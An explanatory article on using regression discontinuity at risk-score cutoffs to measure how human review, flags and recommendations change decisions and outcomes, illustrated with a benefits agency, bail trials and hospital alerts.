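# Regression discontinuity at algorithmic risk-score cutoffs: measuring the effect of human review

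## How does a regression discontinuity at a risk-score cutoff work?

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method that estimates the effect of something people receive only if their score on some measure reaches a cutoff. In the classic case, a foundation gives a scholarship to every pupil who reaches a certain exam mark, and an analyst compares the pupils who just reached it with those who just missed it. The two groups had nearly the same marks, so if they later fare very differently, the scholarship is the likely reason.

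Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices now use algorithms to give many cases a risk score, which expresses how likely some outcome is. They handle a case differently once its score reaches a cutoff, often by requiring a person to review it. The score's accuracy doesn't show whether that review changes anything. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) criticise institutions for mostly benchmarking such systems for accuracy, when a prediction affects people only through the decisions that follow from it. They mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored it, which measuring the tool's accuracy would not have revealed.

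Suppose a benefits agency scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claim is invalid. It pays claims below 70 automatically and sends the rest to a reviewer, who may refuse them. The agency wants to know how review affects claimants, so it looks at whether they fall behind on rent in the next six months, which it can observe for both paid and refused claims.

### The comparison at the cutoff

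A regression discontinuity estimates the effect of review by comparing claims just below the cutoff with claims just above it. Suppose the agency reviews claims that score 70 or above, and 12% of claimants just below 70 fall into arrears, compared with 15% just above. The three-point difference is a much better guess at the effect of review than the difference between all reviewed and all unreviewed claimants. That difference might be 13 points, with arrears at 6% below 70 and 19% at 70 or above, but review would not explain all of it. People whose claims score 90 may have irregular earnings, a recent move or missing paperwork, and many of them would have fallen behind however the agency had handled the claim.

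A raw comparison of cases above and below the cutoff can even get the sign of the effect wrong. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) rework Meyersson's study of Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections, in which the score is the Islamic party's margin of victory and the cutoff is zero. Across all municipalities, fewer young women finished high school under Islamic mayors than under other mayors. But among municipalities where the Islamic party barely won or barely lost, more young women finished under Islamic mayors. The overall gap was negative because educational attainment fell as the party's vote rose, regardless of who became mayor.

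A regression discontinuity assumes that a claim scoring 69.9 resembles one scoring 70.1. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* (Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen, 2016) gives the usual reason, which is random noise in the measurement. Doctors used to start HIV treatment when a patient's count of a certain immune cell fell below a threshold. That count varies with measurement error, exercise and smoking, so which side of the threshold a borderline patient fell on was close to random. An algorithm normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so the noise has to come from the inputs, such as a payslip that arrived a day late or a digit missing from an address.

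The formal version uses potential outcomes. Each claim $i$ has two of them: $Y_i(1)$, whether the claimant falls into arrears if the claim goes to a reviewer, and $Y_i(0)$, whether the claimant does so if the agency pays automatically. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect of review on a single claim. Averages are more tractable. Write $X_i$ for the running variable, meaning the score as the analyst uses it to place each claim below or above the cutoff. Below 70 the data trace out the average of $Y_i(0)$ at each score, and from 70 upwards they trace out the average of $Y_i(1)$. At no score does the analyst see both curves, but at 70 one of them stops and the other starts, and the vertical distance between them is the effect of review on claims that score 70:

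$$\tau = E[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\mid X_i=70] = \lim_{x\downarrow 70}E[Y_i\mid X_i=x]\;-\;\lim_{x\uparrow 70}E[Y_i\mid X_i=x]$$

The first limit is the value that average arrears approach as the score falls toward 70, and the second is the value they approach as the score rises toward 70. The jump is the difference between the two limits.

The second equals sign holds only under the continuity assumption, which is that without the mandatory review, average arrears would change smoothly as the score passes through 70. The formal result also requires average arrears under review to change smoothly there. Arrears can rise steeply with the score, as long as nothing other than the review makes them jump at 70. If the agency also suspended housing support for everyone at 70 or above, arrears would jump there even without review, and the measured jump would combine the two effects.

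Some analysts make a stronger assumption than continuity, that within a small window around the cutoff the score is unrelated to the outcome, so the window amounts to a randomised experiment. That is a lot to assume of a risk score, which was built to predict trouble with claims and presumably does so a little even between 68 and 72. The continuity assumption allows the outcome to change gradually with the score.

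Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, trace the method to Thistlethwaite and Campbell, who proposed it in 1960 for settings where nobody could assign treatment at random. It got little attention at first. Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw formalized it in 2001, and the equation above is essentially theirs. They require the two average-outcome curves to be continuous at the cutoff and cases to exist near it. The second condition may not hold if the agency seldom gives scores around 70.

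The design described so far is sharp, meaning the cutoff fully determines which claims get reviewed. If staff skip some claims above 70 or review some below it, the design is fuzzy, and crossing the cutoff only raises the probability of review.

### Estimating the jump

Very few claims score exactly 70, so the analyst has to estimate the two limits from claims with scores further away. The analyst usually starts by graphing the data. Even a large jump can be hard to see in a scatter plot of thousands of individual claims, so the analyst divides the scores into bins, such as 65 to 70 and 70 to 75, and plots the average outcome in each.

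Binned averages help readers see the pattern in the data, but the difference between the two bins next to the cutoff is not the estimate of the jump. In the Turkish data, with bins five points wide, the share of women finishing high school was 13.8% in the bin just below zero and 15.4% in the bin just above. That gap is about 1.5 percentage points, while the preferred estimate of the jump is 3.02. Part of the discrepancy arises because attainment falls as the margin rises, so the average for the bin from 0 to 5 is lower than the value right at 0, and the average for the bin below is higher than the value just below 0. In the benefits case the slope runs the other way, and comparing bins would exaggerate the harm.

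Hence the second step, a straight line on each side. The analyst fits one line to the claims below 70 and another to those at or above it, reads off where each line meets 70, and subtracts. A single regression gives the same answer:

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau\,\mathbf{1}[X_i\ge 70]+\beta\,(X_i-70)+\gamma\,(X_i-70)\,\mathbf{1}[X_i\ge 70]+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[X_i\ge 70]$ equals one for claims at or above the cutoff and zero otherwise, $\beta$ is the slope below the cutoff, $\beta+\gamma$ is the slope above it, and $\tau$ is the jump. Claims nearer the cutoff get more weight. The usual triangular weights fall linearly from one at the cutoff to zero at the edge of the bandwidth, the distance from 70 within which claims enter the estimate. With a bandwidth of 10, a claim at 71 gets a weight of 0.9, a claim at 78 gets 0.2, and a claim at 81 gets 0. The shape of the weights rarely changes the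 estimate much.

Earlier studies often fitted a fourth- or fifth-order polynomial to the full range of scores on each side of the cutoff. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik's practical guide advises against this. Such curves fit well overall but poorly at their ends, and both curves end at the cutoff.

The bandwidth matters a great deal. Suppose the analyst keeps only claims between 68 and 72. They are very alike, but there may be just a few hundred of them, and the estimate will swing with the luck of who happened to claim. That is variance. Widening the range to 50 to 90 brings in thousands more. But if arrears creep up until 65 and then climb steeply, a straight line through the bend arrives at 70 at the wrong height, and no quantity of data at that bandwidth will cure it. That is bias. For straight-line fits, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

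$$h^4B^2+\frac{V}{nh}$$

where $h$ is the bandwidth, $n$ the number of claims, $B$ a measure of how much the true curves bend near the cutoff, and $V$ a measure of how noisy the outcomes are and how thinly claims lie around 70. The first term grows with the bandwidth and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest at

$$h^*=\left(\frac{V}{4B^2}\right)^{1/5}n^{-1/5}$$

The bandwidth should be wider when outcomes are noisier and narrower when the curves bend more sharply. Because of the fifth root, it shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so an agency with thirty-two times as many claims would only halve its bandwidth. Standard software estimates $B$ and $V$ from the data and calculates the bandwidth, which also removes the temptation to try different bandwidths until one gives a pleasing answer. For the Turkish elections, this gave a bandwidth of 17.2 percentage points, which kept 795 of the 2,629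 municipalities.

The best bandwidth for the estimate allows some bias in order to reduce variance, but the textbook confidence interval is correct only if the bias is negligible. Using them together gives an interval that contains the true effect less often than its stated confidence level. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend estimating the bias from the curvature of the data, subtracting it, and then widening the interval because the bias estimate is itself uncertain.

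On the Turkish data, the ordinary 95% interval around the 3.02-point estimate runs from 0.223 to 5.817, which excludes zero. The corrected interval runs from −0.309 to 6.276, which includes it. The estimated bias was only about 0.04 of a point. Nearly all of the change comes from accounting for uncertainty in that bias estimate, which raised the standard error from 1.427 to 1.680. Readers of a cutoff study with a barely significant result should check which interval it reports.

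Analysts can often narrow the interval by adding facts that predate the score, such as household size or earlier claims, to the regression. In the Turkish case, this shortened the corrected interval by about a tenth, so that it excluded zero (0.194 to 6.132), while the estimate barely changed, to 3.108. Adding these facts only improves precision. If claims on the two sides of 70 already differ in household size, including it in the regression generally won't make the comparison valid.

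### What the agency has to have on file

Algorithmic scoring suits this method unusually well. The agency's computers log a score for every claim, often with decimals, and claimants who have never heard of the score will find it hard to aim for a 69. An administrator also chose the cutoff and wrote it down, so the analyst can check the rule against the records. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider this ability to check the main reason to trust the design more than other non-experimental methods.

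The log must keep the score each claim had when it was routed, though. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship whose applicants can appeal their exam grade. The parents who appeal successfully may well be the ones who also help most with homework, so the pupils just above the cutoff after appeals are no longer comparable to those just below it. Using the original grades avoids this problem. At the benefits agency, a reviewer might correct a claimant's income, causing the system to replace the original score of 72 with 66. In the database, that claim now looks like one that was never due for review. The analyst needs the original 72, the version of the algorithm that produced it, and the cutoff in force that day.

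Rounding is also a problem. If the log records only whole numbers, there are no claims at 69.9, and the closest comparison is between claims scored 69 and 70. Some tools produce few distinct scores even without rounding, because an officer adds up points for a handful of facts. With scores that coarse, the analyst can't compare claims ever closer to the cutoff and has to use other methods.

A "regression discontinuity in time" uses the number of days from a change, rather than the risk score, as the running variable. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which had no research-based risk scores for arrested people until 14 January 2013 and from that day scored over 75% of them. They compared defendants booked shortly before that date with defendants booked shortly after. The arithmetic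 is the same as at a score cutoff, but their estimate measures the effect of a county adopting scoring, averaged over defendants at every level of risk. A comparison at a score of 70 measures the effect of crossing the cutoff in a system that already has scores, and only for cases near 70. Unlike a comparison at a score cutoff, the design in time fails if anything else changed that January, such as a court's practice or the mix of arrests.

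### Checking the assumption

Analysts cannot test the continuity assumption directly, because they cannot see what would have happened to claims just above 70 without review. Instead, they test things that should be true if the assumption holds.

One check is covariate balance. The analyst takes facts that were settled before the agency scored the claim, such as the claimant's age or number of children, and runs the whole procedure on each as though it were the outcome, choosing a separate bandwidth each time. Review cannot have changed anyone's age, so a clear jump in age at the cutoff means the two groups already differed. An isolated significant result is not a concern. Sloan and colleagues made 21 such estimates around their cutoff date and found two significant ones, both close to zero, which they attributed to chance.

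However, a small study can miss an imbalance because its estimates are imprecise. In the Turkish data, none of nine background variables jumped significantly at the cutoff. But the estimated jump in the share of young men finishing high school was 1.56 points, half the size of the effect on women, with an interval from −1.757 to 4.862. The test therefore could not rule out an imbalance as large as the effect itself.

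A similar check uses placebo cutoffs. The analyst pretends that the cutoff is 60 and looks for a jump there among automatically paid claims, then does the same at 80 among reviewed ones. The handling of claims doesn't change at either score, so a jump at either would suggest that outcomes in these data can jump for reasons unrelated to review. Here too, finding no jump is informative only if the sample is large enough to detect one. At one placebo cutoff in the Turkish data, the estimated effect was 3.77 points, larger than the estimate at the real cutoff but too imprecise to count as an effect.

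Analysts also repeat the estimate with somewhat narrower and wider bandwidths, and again without the cases closest to the cutoff, because those cases influence the fitted lines most and are the most likely to have manipulated scores. Dropping only 13 municipalities, those within 0.3 points of zero, moved the Turkish estimate from 3.02 to 3.41. A density test, which looks for an unexpected jump in the number of cases at the cutoff, checks for manipulation more directly.

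An agency may run a new algorithm for some months before acting on it, scoring every claim but showing the scores to no one. This allows a check that most other settings do not. During those months, claims scoring 69 and 71 received the same treatment, so arrears should change smoothly across 70. A jump in that period would mean that something other than review happens at 70. Placebo cutoffs at 60 and 80 cannot rule this out, because outcomes may be smooth there and still jump at 70. The check works only if the agency kept those early scores, and if the algorithm and the kind of people claiming stayed much the same once review began.

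## Does the jump at the cutoff measure the flag, the review or the override?

If the agency's data pass these checks, the jump at 70 is the effect of something the agency does at 70. The jump doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewers' overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from what the algorithm decided or recommended. At the benefits agency, a reviewer overrides the algorithm by refusing a claim that the agency would otherwise have paid, and chance doesn't pick the claims that reviewers refuse. A late payslip may push a claim from 69.9 to 70.1 and so cause a reviewer to open the file, but what the reviewer does next depends on what is in it.

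The cutoff comes close to randomising what the institution's rule triggers there, whether that is a flag, a mandatory review or a different recommendation, but it does not randomise overrides. A randomised trial can have the same limit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge sets the terms on which arrested people go free before trial. For every case, clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. They gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. This made it close to random which cases came with a printout, but the judge could still follow it or ignore it.

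"The effect of the algorithm" can mean several things. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, separate the policy of using an algorithm from the score, the label the score leads to, the decision someone makes, and the outcome. At the benefits agency, the policy would be the adoption of scoring, the score 72, the label "due for review", the decision a refusal, and the outcome rent arrears. They write that a regression discontinuity estimates the effect of the label, and only at the threshold.

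The effect of the score itself is hard even to define. Liu and colleagues point out that an algorithm usually computes the score from the recorded facts of the case, so an analyst can't compare how claimants fared in two claims with identical facts but scores of 40 and 80.

Raji and colleagues want evaluators to estimate separately how algorithms change decisions and how those decisions change outcomes, because the remedies differ. If refusals don't jump at 70, the agency should look at how its staff use the label. If refusals do jump but outcomes don't improve for anyone, a clearer screen won't help, and the agency should reconsider what it does with risky claims.

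### Who decides on each side of the cutoff

The meaning of a jump depends mostly on who makes the decision on each side of the cutoff. Institutions commonly use one of four arrangements. In the table, the default decision is the one that stands if no person changes it.

| Below the cutoff | Above the cutoff | What the jump measures |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's default decision stands | A person reviews the case and can change the decision | Human review compared with the unreviewed algorithm |
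| A person decides | A person decides and sees a flag | How people respond to the flag |
| A person decides and sees one recommendation | A person decides and sees the opposite recommendation | How people respond to the change of recommendation |
| A person decides | An action is mandatory unless a supervisor waives it | The mandatory action, with its waivers, compared with ordinary discretion |

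The benefits agency uses the first arrangement, the only one that compares human review with the unreviewed algorithm. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, study software of this kind, in which a model decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. The running variable is a score for how likely the person is to do better than the model. If the outcome is whether the decision was right, the jump equals the person's accuracy minus the model's for cases at the cutoff. In their tests on galaxy images, where the model classified better than the people did, a few of the jumps were significantly negative.

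If the reviewer can see the score, comparing cases on either side of the cutoff shows how decisions by the algorithm alone differ from those of a person working with it. It doesn't show how the same person would decide without the score.

Hospital alerts usually work differently, because clinicians look after patients on both sides of the threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses scores that hospitals calculate from vital signs, with an alert when a score crosses a threshold. The jump in patients' outcomes estimates the effect of the alert. If deaths don't jump, the staff may be ignoring the alerts, or they may already have noticed which patients were getting worse. This result wouldn't show whether the clinicians make a difference, since patients just below the threshold had clinicians too.

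A flag or recommendation can also change many decisions without changing the average. In the trial that Imai and colleagues ran, the judge released people on a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no money, at nearly the same rate without a printout (705 of 943 cases) as with one (705 of 948). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision in a slightly updated version of the data with the algorithm's recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The printout seems to have made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

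A flag could change decisions in both directions at a cutoff. It might lead one caseworker to refuse a claim they would otherwise have paid, and another to read the file more carefully, find the missing payslip and pay a claim they would otherwise have refused. The jump in refusals is the first kind of change minus the second, so a small jump doesn't mean that staff ignore the flag.

What the jump measures also depends on whether caseworkers can see the score. If the screen shows 69.9 for one claim and 70.1 for another, the flag adds no information, and any jump in refusals is a reaction to the flag itself. If the screen shows only the flag, caseworkers have to guess the risk from it. Suppose 5% of unflagged claims, 35% of flagged claims and 20% of claims scoring 70 are invalid. A caseworker who knows only the averages for flagged and unflagged claims will reasonably treat a claim at 69.9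 as a 5% risk and a claim at 70.1 as a 35% risk, although both are really at about 20%. The jump in refusals will therefore be large.

When the recommendation flips at the cutoff, people may follow it for reasons other than what they learn about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency in Kentucky bail cases made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. Similarly, a caseworker who pays a claim that turns out to be fraudulent may have to answer for it if the recommendation was against paying, but probably won't if they followed the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker whose preferences depend on the recommendation, and who can make worse decisions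 than someone who treats it purely as information. In the model, withholding some recommendations can improve outcomes, even though it leaves the decision-maker with less information.

With flags and flipped recommendations, the algorithm never decides a case alone, so the jump can't show whether people do better than the algorithm would. Ben-Michael and colleagues had the same problem in Dane County. The judge received the algorithm's printout in randomly chosen cases, so they could estimate how much it changed the judge's error rate, and they found no significant change. They could only calculate a range for the error rate of the algorithm deciding alone. They could see how people behaved when the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge required no money. But in 7.4% of the cases with a printout, the judge set cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how those people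 would have behaved on a signature bond.

Assuming the best and then the worst about such cases gives the two ends of the range. In this trial the range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge for missed court dates and for new violent crime. An analyst studying a flag at a cutoff would have the same gap in the data and could at best calculate a similar range.

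The mandatory action differs from the other cases because the rule takes a decision away from the person who would normally make it. Suppose caseworkers suspend 30% of claims that score just below 70. At 70 or above, suspension is automatic unless a supervisor waives it, and supervisors waive 15%. The share suspended jumps from 30% to 85% at the cutoff, and the resulting change in arrears measures the effect of replacing the caseworkers' discretion with this rule and its waivers. To estimate the effect of the waivers alone, the agency would need comparable claims for which no supervisor could lift the suspension, and it has none. The comparison also doesn't test the algorithm against human judgment, because people decide every claim below the cutoff and can still intervene above it.

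### Errors that review corrects and errors it introduces

When the algorithm decides cases below the cutoff and a person reviews those above it, the reviewer can change a wrong default decision to a right one (a corrected error) or a right one to a wrong one (an introduced error). An analyst can use the cutoff to learn whether review helps overall and, under certain conditions, the rate of each kind of change.

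Suppose the agency reviews every claim at or above the cutoff and none below it, and consider the claims that score 70. The agency can only pay or refuse, and it pays by default. For each claim, $D^0$ is the default decision, $D^1$ is the decision after review and $T$ is the correct decision. Among these claims, $c$ is the share where review corrects an error, $i$ is the share where review introduces an error, and $o$ is the share that reviewers override. The error rate is $e_0$ for the default decisions and $e_1$ after review.

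An override means that $D^1$ differs from $D^0$. With only two possible decisions, exactly one of them equals $T$. So every override either corrects an error or introduces one:

$$o=c+i$$

Now compare the two error rates. If the default is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, there is no error before or after. If the default is wrong and the reviewer leaves it alone, the error counts in both rates and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. That leaves only the overrides:

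$$e_0-e_1=c-i$$

Adding the two equations gives $2c$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $2i$:

$$c=\frac{o+(e_0-e_1)}{2},\qquad i=\frac{o-(e_0-e_1)}{2}$$

The claims just below 70 give $e_0$, because the agency paid them without review, and the claims just above give $e_1$ and $o$. Suppose errors fall from 20% to 14% at the cutoff and reviewers override 10% of claims. Then $c=(10+6)/2=8$ and $i=(10-6)/2=2$. Out of every 100 claims, the agency would have wrongly paid 20 without review. Reviewers stop 8 of those and miss 12. They also refuse 2 valid claims, for a total of 14 errors.

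The fall in the error rate alone would not have settled this. A six-point fall could come from reviewers who refuse six invalid claims and no valid ones, or from reviewers who refuse all 20 invalid claims and 14 valid ones. The override rate distinguishes the two cases, since it is 6% in the first and 34% in the second.

Whether correcting eight errors outweighs introducing two depends on how much harm each kind does. If refusing a valid claim does four times as much harm as paying an invalid one, the two introduced errors do as much harm as the eight corrections prevent, and review has no net benefit even before counting the reviewers' salaries. Ben-Michael and colleagues include a weight for relative harm in their measure of error, so readers who disagree about the harms can see at what weight the conclusion changes.

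Any uncertainty about the fall carries over to both rates. If the override rate is known to be 10% but the interval for the fall runs from two to ten percentage points, corrected errors could be from 6% to 10% and introduced errors from 4% down to zero. An estimated fall larger than the override rate would imply a negative number of introduced errors. The estimate may be noisy, or one of the conditions behind the calculation may not hold.

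The calculation requires that a claim's validity not depend on what the reviewer does. This fails if a reviewer's phone call leads a claimant to register as a jobseeker and so become eligible, because the review has changed the correct decision. The analyst must also observe whether claims are valid well enough to estimate the error rate on both sides of the cutoff, which is often impossible when an institution learns the outcome only for cases it decided one way.

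The default must also be the same on both sides of the cutoff. The 20% error rate below 70 is the right baseline only if the agency would also have paid the claims just above 70 without review. Suppose the software changes the default to refusal at 70. Since 80% of these claims are valid, the default error rate just above the cutoff would be 80%, and a reviewer would override the default by paying a claim. The reviewers' error rate would then have to be compared with 80% instead of 20%.

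It also matters that reviewers have only two possible decisions. If they can also reduce a payment, an override may replace one wrong amount with another, which neither corrects an error nor introduces one. If staff skip some reviews, the figures reflect the rule as staff apply it, and the skipped claims dilute them.

An agency that can check whether each reviewed claim was valid may not need the cutoff. Because the default was to pay, it can count how many invalid claims and how many valid claims the reviewers refused. Palomba and colleagues make the same point about systems that defer some cases to a person. If the model's decisions on those cases are recorded, an analyst can compare them with the person's decisions case by case.

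Counting also covers all reviewed cases, including those far from the cutoff. In one test on artificial data, the model kept 20% of the cases and handed the rest to people. Handing over a case at the cutoff lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points, but accuracy rose on average across all the cases handed over. Direct counting can also measure the effect for each group separately. On a set of chest X-rays, handing cases to people clearly improved accuracy for male patients but not for female patients.

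The cutoff becomes useful when nobody can check the decision on each claim against the truth. Outside auditors might report the error rate at each score without naming the claims, while the agency's system records how often reviewers refuse. The two equations then combine these averages. If a vendor won't disclose what its model would have decided on the cases it passed to reviewers, the override rate may be unknown as well. The jump then gives only the net change in errors.

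### Comparing overridden claims with the rest

The error calculation works because there are only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong decision always makes it right, and vice versa. An override's effect on the claimant's life can't be deduced this way. To find out how refusals affect rent arrears, an agency might take all reviewed claims scoring between 70 and 71 and compare those that reviewers refused with those they paid. This is not a regression discontinuity, even though the scores are nearly identical, because all of these claims lie on the same side of the cutoff and the reviewers decided which ones to refuse.

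Reviewers use information that the score lacks. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. The Public Safety Assessment uses only age and criminal history. Two people with the same scores could therefore look very different to the judge, for reasons that may also affect whether they return to court.

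Suppose that the agency refuses 10% of claims just above 70, and that 60% of those refused claimants fall into arrears, compared with 10% of those whose claims reviewers paid. The overall arrears rate just above 70 is then 15%, three points higher than the 12% just below it. The 50-point gap between refused and paid claimants is not the effect of refusal, because reviewers may have refused people whose bank statements showed irregular income, and many of them would have missed their rent anyway.

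If review affects arrears only by causing refusals, the size of the bias can be calculated. The 90% of claimants whom reviewers paid would have had an arrears rate of 10% without review too. Since the average without review is 12%, the other 10% of claimants would have had a rate of 30%. Refusal raised their rate to 60%, an effect of 30 percentage points. The other 20 points of the gap between refused and paid claimants come from differences that existed before review. The bias could run the other way if reviewers made exceptions for the most desperate claimants, which would make refusal look less harmful than it is.

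Narrowing the bandwidth doesn't remove this bias, because reviewers choose in the same way even among claims that score exactly 70. Controlling for household size or past claims removes only the part of the bias that those records capture. Liu and colleagues warn that an analyst can't tell from the recorded data whether a caseworker used unrecorded information, so the analyst has to know how caseworkers do their work. A balance test at the cutoff can't detect the bias either, because it compares claimants just above 70 with those just below, not refused claimants with paid ones.

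The 30-point figure is the three-point jump in arrears divided by the ten-point jump in refusals. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) uses this approach for algorithms in general. It treats the algorithm's recommendation as an "instrument", a source of near-random variation in the final decision, which a person may make. The approach assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only by changing that decision, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction.

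Narita and Yata's own case is the relief money that the US government allocated to hospitals by formula during the COVID-19 pandemic. A simple regression implied that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they used eligibility as the instrument and compared hospitals with similar chances of qualifying, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per million dollars, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect on patient numbers. The exclusion restriction is fairly believable there, because eligibility probably does little for a hospital except bring in money.

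That assumption is much harder to believe for human review, because a reviewer takes time, and a claimant who waits three extra weeks may miss the rent even if the reviewer eventually approves the claim. If the wait alone adds one point to average arrears above the cutoff, refusals account for only two of the three points, and the effect of a refusal is 20 points. The effect of sending claims to review is three points in both calculations, but the estimated effect of a refusal changes because it depends on an assumption about delay that the cutoff can't test.

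Even if the exclusion restriction holds, the result is an average for the claims that these reviewers refused at this score. Stricter reviewers would refuse other people, for whom the effect might differ. The average can also hide large differences in skill between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so a cutoff study that pooled all the judges would describe neither group well.

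Reviewers don't decide cases at random, so some researchers use differences between reviewers to estimate the effect of their decisions. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others, a defendant's chance of a harsh decision depends partly on which judge they happen to get. This randomness is much closer to the decision itself, but it comes from how the court assigns judges, not from a score cutoff.

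### When several things change at the same cutoff

So far the rule has done one thing at 70, but real rules often do several. An agency might put a red label on the claim, recommend refusal, require written reasons from anyone who pays it, and give the file to a senior caseworker with twice as much time. All four changes happen at the same score, so the jump is their combined effect. More data won't separate them, because every claim near 70 gets all four or none.

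Even the Dane County printout combined the scores with a recommendation and the person's age and criminal history. If it changed a decision, the judge may have been persuaded by the recommendation, or may just have found an old conviction easier to spot on a single sheet. Similarly, under Kentucky's House Bill 463, which Liu and colleagues describe, judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and to give a justification if they didn't. Judges who complied may have trusted the assessment or may have wanted to avoid writing the justification.

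Measuring the whole bundle is a problem only for some questions. If the agency is choosing between its whole procedure and no procedure for claims near 70, it needs to know the effect of the bundle. The problem arises when someone calls the jump "the effect of human review", or when the agency wants to drop the expensive part and keep the rest. If the benefit came from the senior caseworker's extra time, keeping only the red label would save money but lose the benefit.

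To separate the parts, the agency has to stop changing them together. It could apply the label at 60 and start the review at 70. The jump at 60 would be the effect of the label, and the jump at 70 would be the effect of adding review to claims that already have the label. However, these are effects on different claims, so adding them up would not give the effect of introducing both at 70. Alternatively, the agency could keep everything at 70 and stop requiring written reasons in March. If nothing else changed around then, the change in the jump would show what the written reasons contributed while the label and the senior caseworker were in place. Choosing at random which claims above 70 need written reasons would give the clearest answer.

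A related difficulty arises when the same caseworkers decide both flagged and unflagged claims, because, as Liu and colleagues note, cases handled by the same decision-maker can affect one another. Caseworkers who spend twice as long on flagged claims may rush the unflagged ones. Errors would then be lower above 70 partly because claims below 70 got less attention than they would have without flags. The jump would still correctly measure the difference between the two groups, but it would overstate how much the agency gained by introducing the flag.

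## Which outcomes can show that review prevented an error?

At the benefits agency's cutoff, refusals jump from zero to 10 in every 100 claims. Reviewers are clearly changing decisions, but they may not be improving them, because the ten refused claims could all be invalid or all be valid. The analyst needs a record of which claims were valid that doesn't depend on whether a reviewer looked at them. The error calculation, in which reviewers stopped 8 of the 20 wrong payments per 100 claims and wrongly refused 2 valid claims, assumed that validity was known, and an agency's own records can easily give different error counts.

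### Outcomes seen only after one decision

A court learns whether someone reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any outcome that one of the possible decisions hides or prevents. In bail data, a detained defendant usually has no recorded misconduct, whatever they would have done if released. Detaining more people therefore lowers recorded misconduct even if the judge chooses them at random.

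Similarly, the benefits agency might discover invalid claims by checking paid claims against employers' payroll records, but not check refused claims because there is no money to recover. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims are invalid and reviewers refuse ten at random. About two of the refused claims would be invalid and eight valid. Errors would rise from 20 to 26, because the agency would still pay 18 invalid claims and would wrongly refuse eight valid ones. But the payroll check doesn't cover refused claims, so the agency might report that review had prevented two errors. The error rate among paid claims wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because 18 invalid claims out of 90 is 20%, the same as below the cutoff.

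The missing errors can still be recovered if the analyst counts valid payments too, and counts them out of all claims. Under the continuity assumption, the share of valid claims is the same just below 70 as just above it. Just below, the agency pays 80 valid claims per 100. If it pays only 72 just above, reviewers must have refused the other eight:

$$\text{valid claims refused}=\text{valid claims paid below}-\text{valid claims paid above}$$

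With the original reviewers, valid payments fall from 80 to 78 and invalid payments from 20 to 12. The analyst can conclude, without checking any refused claims, that reviewers corrected eight errors and introduced two.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a version of this result for their trial in Dane County, where the judge decided every case, with the algorithm's printout in one group and without it in the other. Nobody can know how many people in either group the judge needlessly required to pay cash bail. But on average, the same number of people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond, so the analyst can calculate how much the printout changed the number of needless cash bail decisions.

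Like the error calculation, this method fails if the review itself changes whether a claim is valid. In Dane County, the printout was unlikely to change arrested people's behaviour directly, because they didn't know whether the judge had one. The institution also has to see the outcome of every claim it pays, and it has to pay some claims on both sides of the cutoff. If it automatically refused every claim on one side, that side would have no outcomes to compare.

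Even a correct count of errors does not measure how many harms were prevented. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond. Some of those people would also have offended on cash bail, so the "right" decision would not have prevented their offenses.

### Errors found by the reviewer

Review can also change how many errors the institution notices. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, mention medical testing, where nobody learns whether an untested patient has the disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar problems in policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

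Below a risk score of 70, the agency discovers perhaps a quarter of its 20 wrong payments, so it records five. Above 70, reviewers stop eight of the 20 and miss 12. But they also collect bank statements and employers' phone numbers, and with these in the file, the agency later discovers two thirds of the 12 and records eight. Recorded wrong payments therefore rise from five to eight at the cutoff even though actual wrong payments fall from 20 to 12, and a manager who saw only the records might cancel a review that works.

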